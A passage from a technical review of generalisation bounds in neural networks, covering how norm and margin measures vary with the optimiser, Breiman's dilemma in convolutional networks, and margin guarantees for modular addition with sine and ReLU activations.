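| Adam | 0.001 | starts at 10⁵ to 10⁶ and falls by four orders of magnitude |

The test error hardly differed between the three. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not help. With SGD, for example, the ratio was about ten times smaller than the path norm but followed the same curve, and both fell faster than the test error. The optimiser also affected how the path norm changed during training. After the network had fitted every training image, the path norm slowly fell under SGD but kept rising under Adam with the same learning rate.

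It is unclear how much of this applies to two-layer networks. ResNet-50 contains normalisation layers that rescale their own inputs, so multiplying the weights before such a layer by 10 can leave the function unchanged, though it changes a norm computed from the raw weights. Zhang and Louis prove that, in networks with this invariance, two training schedules can produce the same predictor at every step while measures that depend on the size of the weights differ by orders of magnitude. In a plain two-layer ReLU network, dividing the margin by the path norm removes this effect.

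Their other explanation does apply to simple models. In linear regression, many weight vectors can fit the data. If training picks the one with the smallest ℓp norm, for p between 1 and 2, the ℓr norm of that solution keeps changing with the sample size n when r is below 2(p − 1) and levels off when r is above it. The same norm can thus scale differently with n depending on which solution the optimiser finds, so a bound that shrinks like 1/√n for one optimiser may stop shrinking for another, even when both learn equally well. Nagarajan and Kolter's norms, whose growth with n changed with the batch size, fit this pattern.

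Zhang and Louis also found that a PAC-Bayes measure that was less sensitive to the optimiser gave nearly identical values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder. Only one bound in their study tracked both the difficulty of the data and the sample size. It uses no trained weights and depends instead on the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training set, so it cannot reflect how the network was trained.

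### Breiman's dilemma

Margins can also improve while test error gets worse. Leo Breiman found this for boosting in 1999. His algorithm arc-gv produced larger margins than the standard method, AdaBoost, over the whole training set, but its test error was higher.

*Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks* reproduces the effect in five-layer convolutional networks. The experiment used CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels shuffled, and margins divided by the product of the layers' spectral norms. Two networks, one with 50 channels per layer and one with 400, began to overfit after about ten epochs.

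In the smaller network, with 92,610 weights, the training margins showed when overfitting began. The small margins kept improving, but the large ones started to shrink at around epoch 10, just as the test error began to rise. Stopping then would have avoided the overfitting. The network could fit the shuffled labels only by losing some confidence on other examples. The larger network, with 5.8 million weights, could fit them without this loss. All its training margins improved throughout, even though its test error also rose.

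This does not contradict the margin bound. The bound adds a complexity term C/γ to the margin error, but the study's method for predicting the trend treats C as a constant and uses only the margins. When C/γ is large, the test error can rise a long way without reaching the bound or affecting the training margins. Test margins did change direction in the larger network, but computing them requires held-out data, which would give the test error directly.

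### Modular addition

Margins do track the test error in one small arithmetic task. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, compared ReLU and sine activations in two-layer networks trained to add ℓ whole numbers between 0 and c − 1 and return the remainder after division by c. The input has c coordinates, each counting how often one of the numbers occurs, and there are c classes.

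In experiments on wide networks with ReLU or sine activations, moderate weight decay raised the normalised margin and the test accuracy together. The normalised margin was the 0.5th percentile of the training margins, divided by the spectral norm of the output layer times the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer for the ReLU, and by the largest absolute row sum of the output layer for the sine. With too much weight decay, the networks no longer fitted the training data and the accuracy dropped.

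The theory predicts this kind of agreement for this architecture, although the networks in each series differed in only one setting. The two activations also use different normalisers, so their margins can't be compared directly.

The proved guarantees are far apart. For the sine, the bound on the test error is of order c/√n if the normalised margin stays above a constant, so for c = 97 it falls below 1 at about 9,400 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The ReLU guarantee is of order

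c · ℓ^(1.5ℓ + 2.5) · 6.34^ℓ · √(ℓ/n),

and requires an enormous width. For ℓ = 3 and c = 97, that means about 30 million neurons, and about 9·10¹⁵ examples before the bound drops below 1. Only 156,849 different inputs exist.

Most of this gap comes from the proof. To guarantee a margin, Huang and Li construct by hand a ReLU network that approximates periodic functions, and this network's normalised margin shrinks exponentially with ℓ. They report that trained ReLU networks reach much larger margins at much smaller widths.
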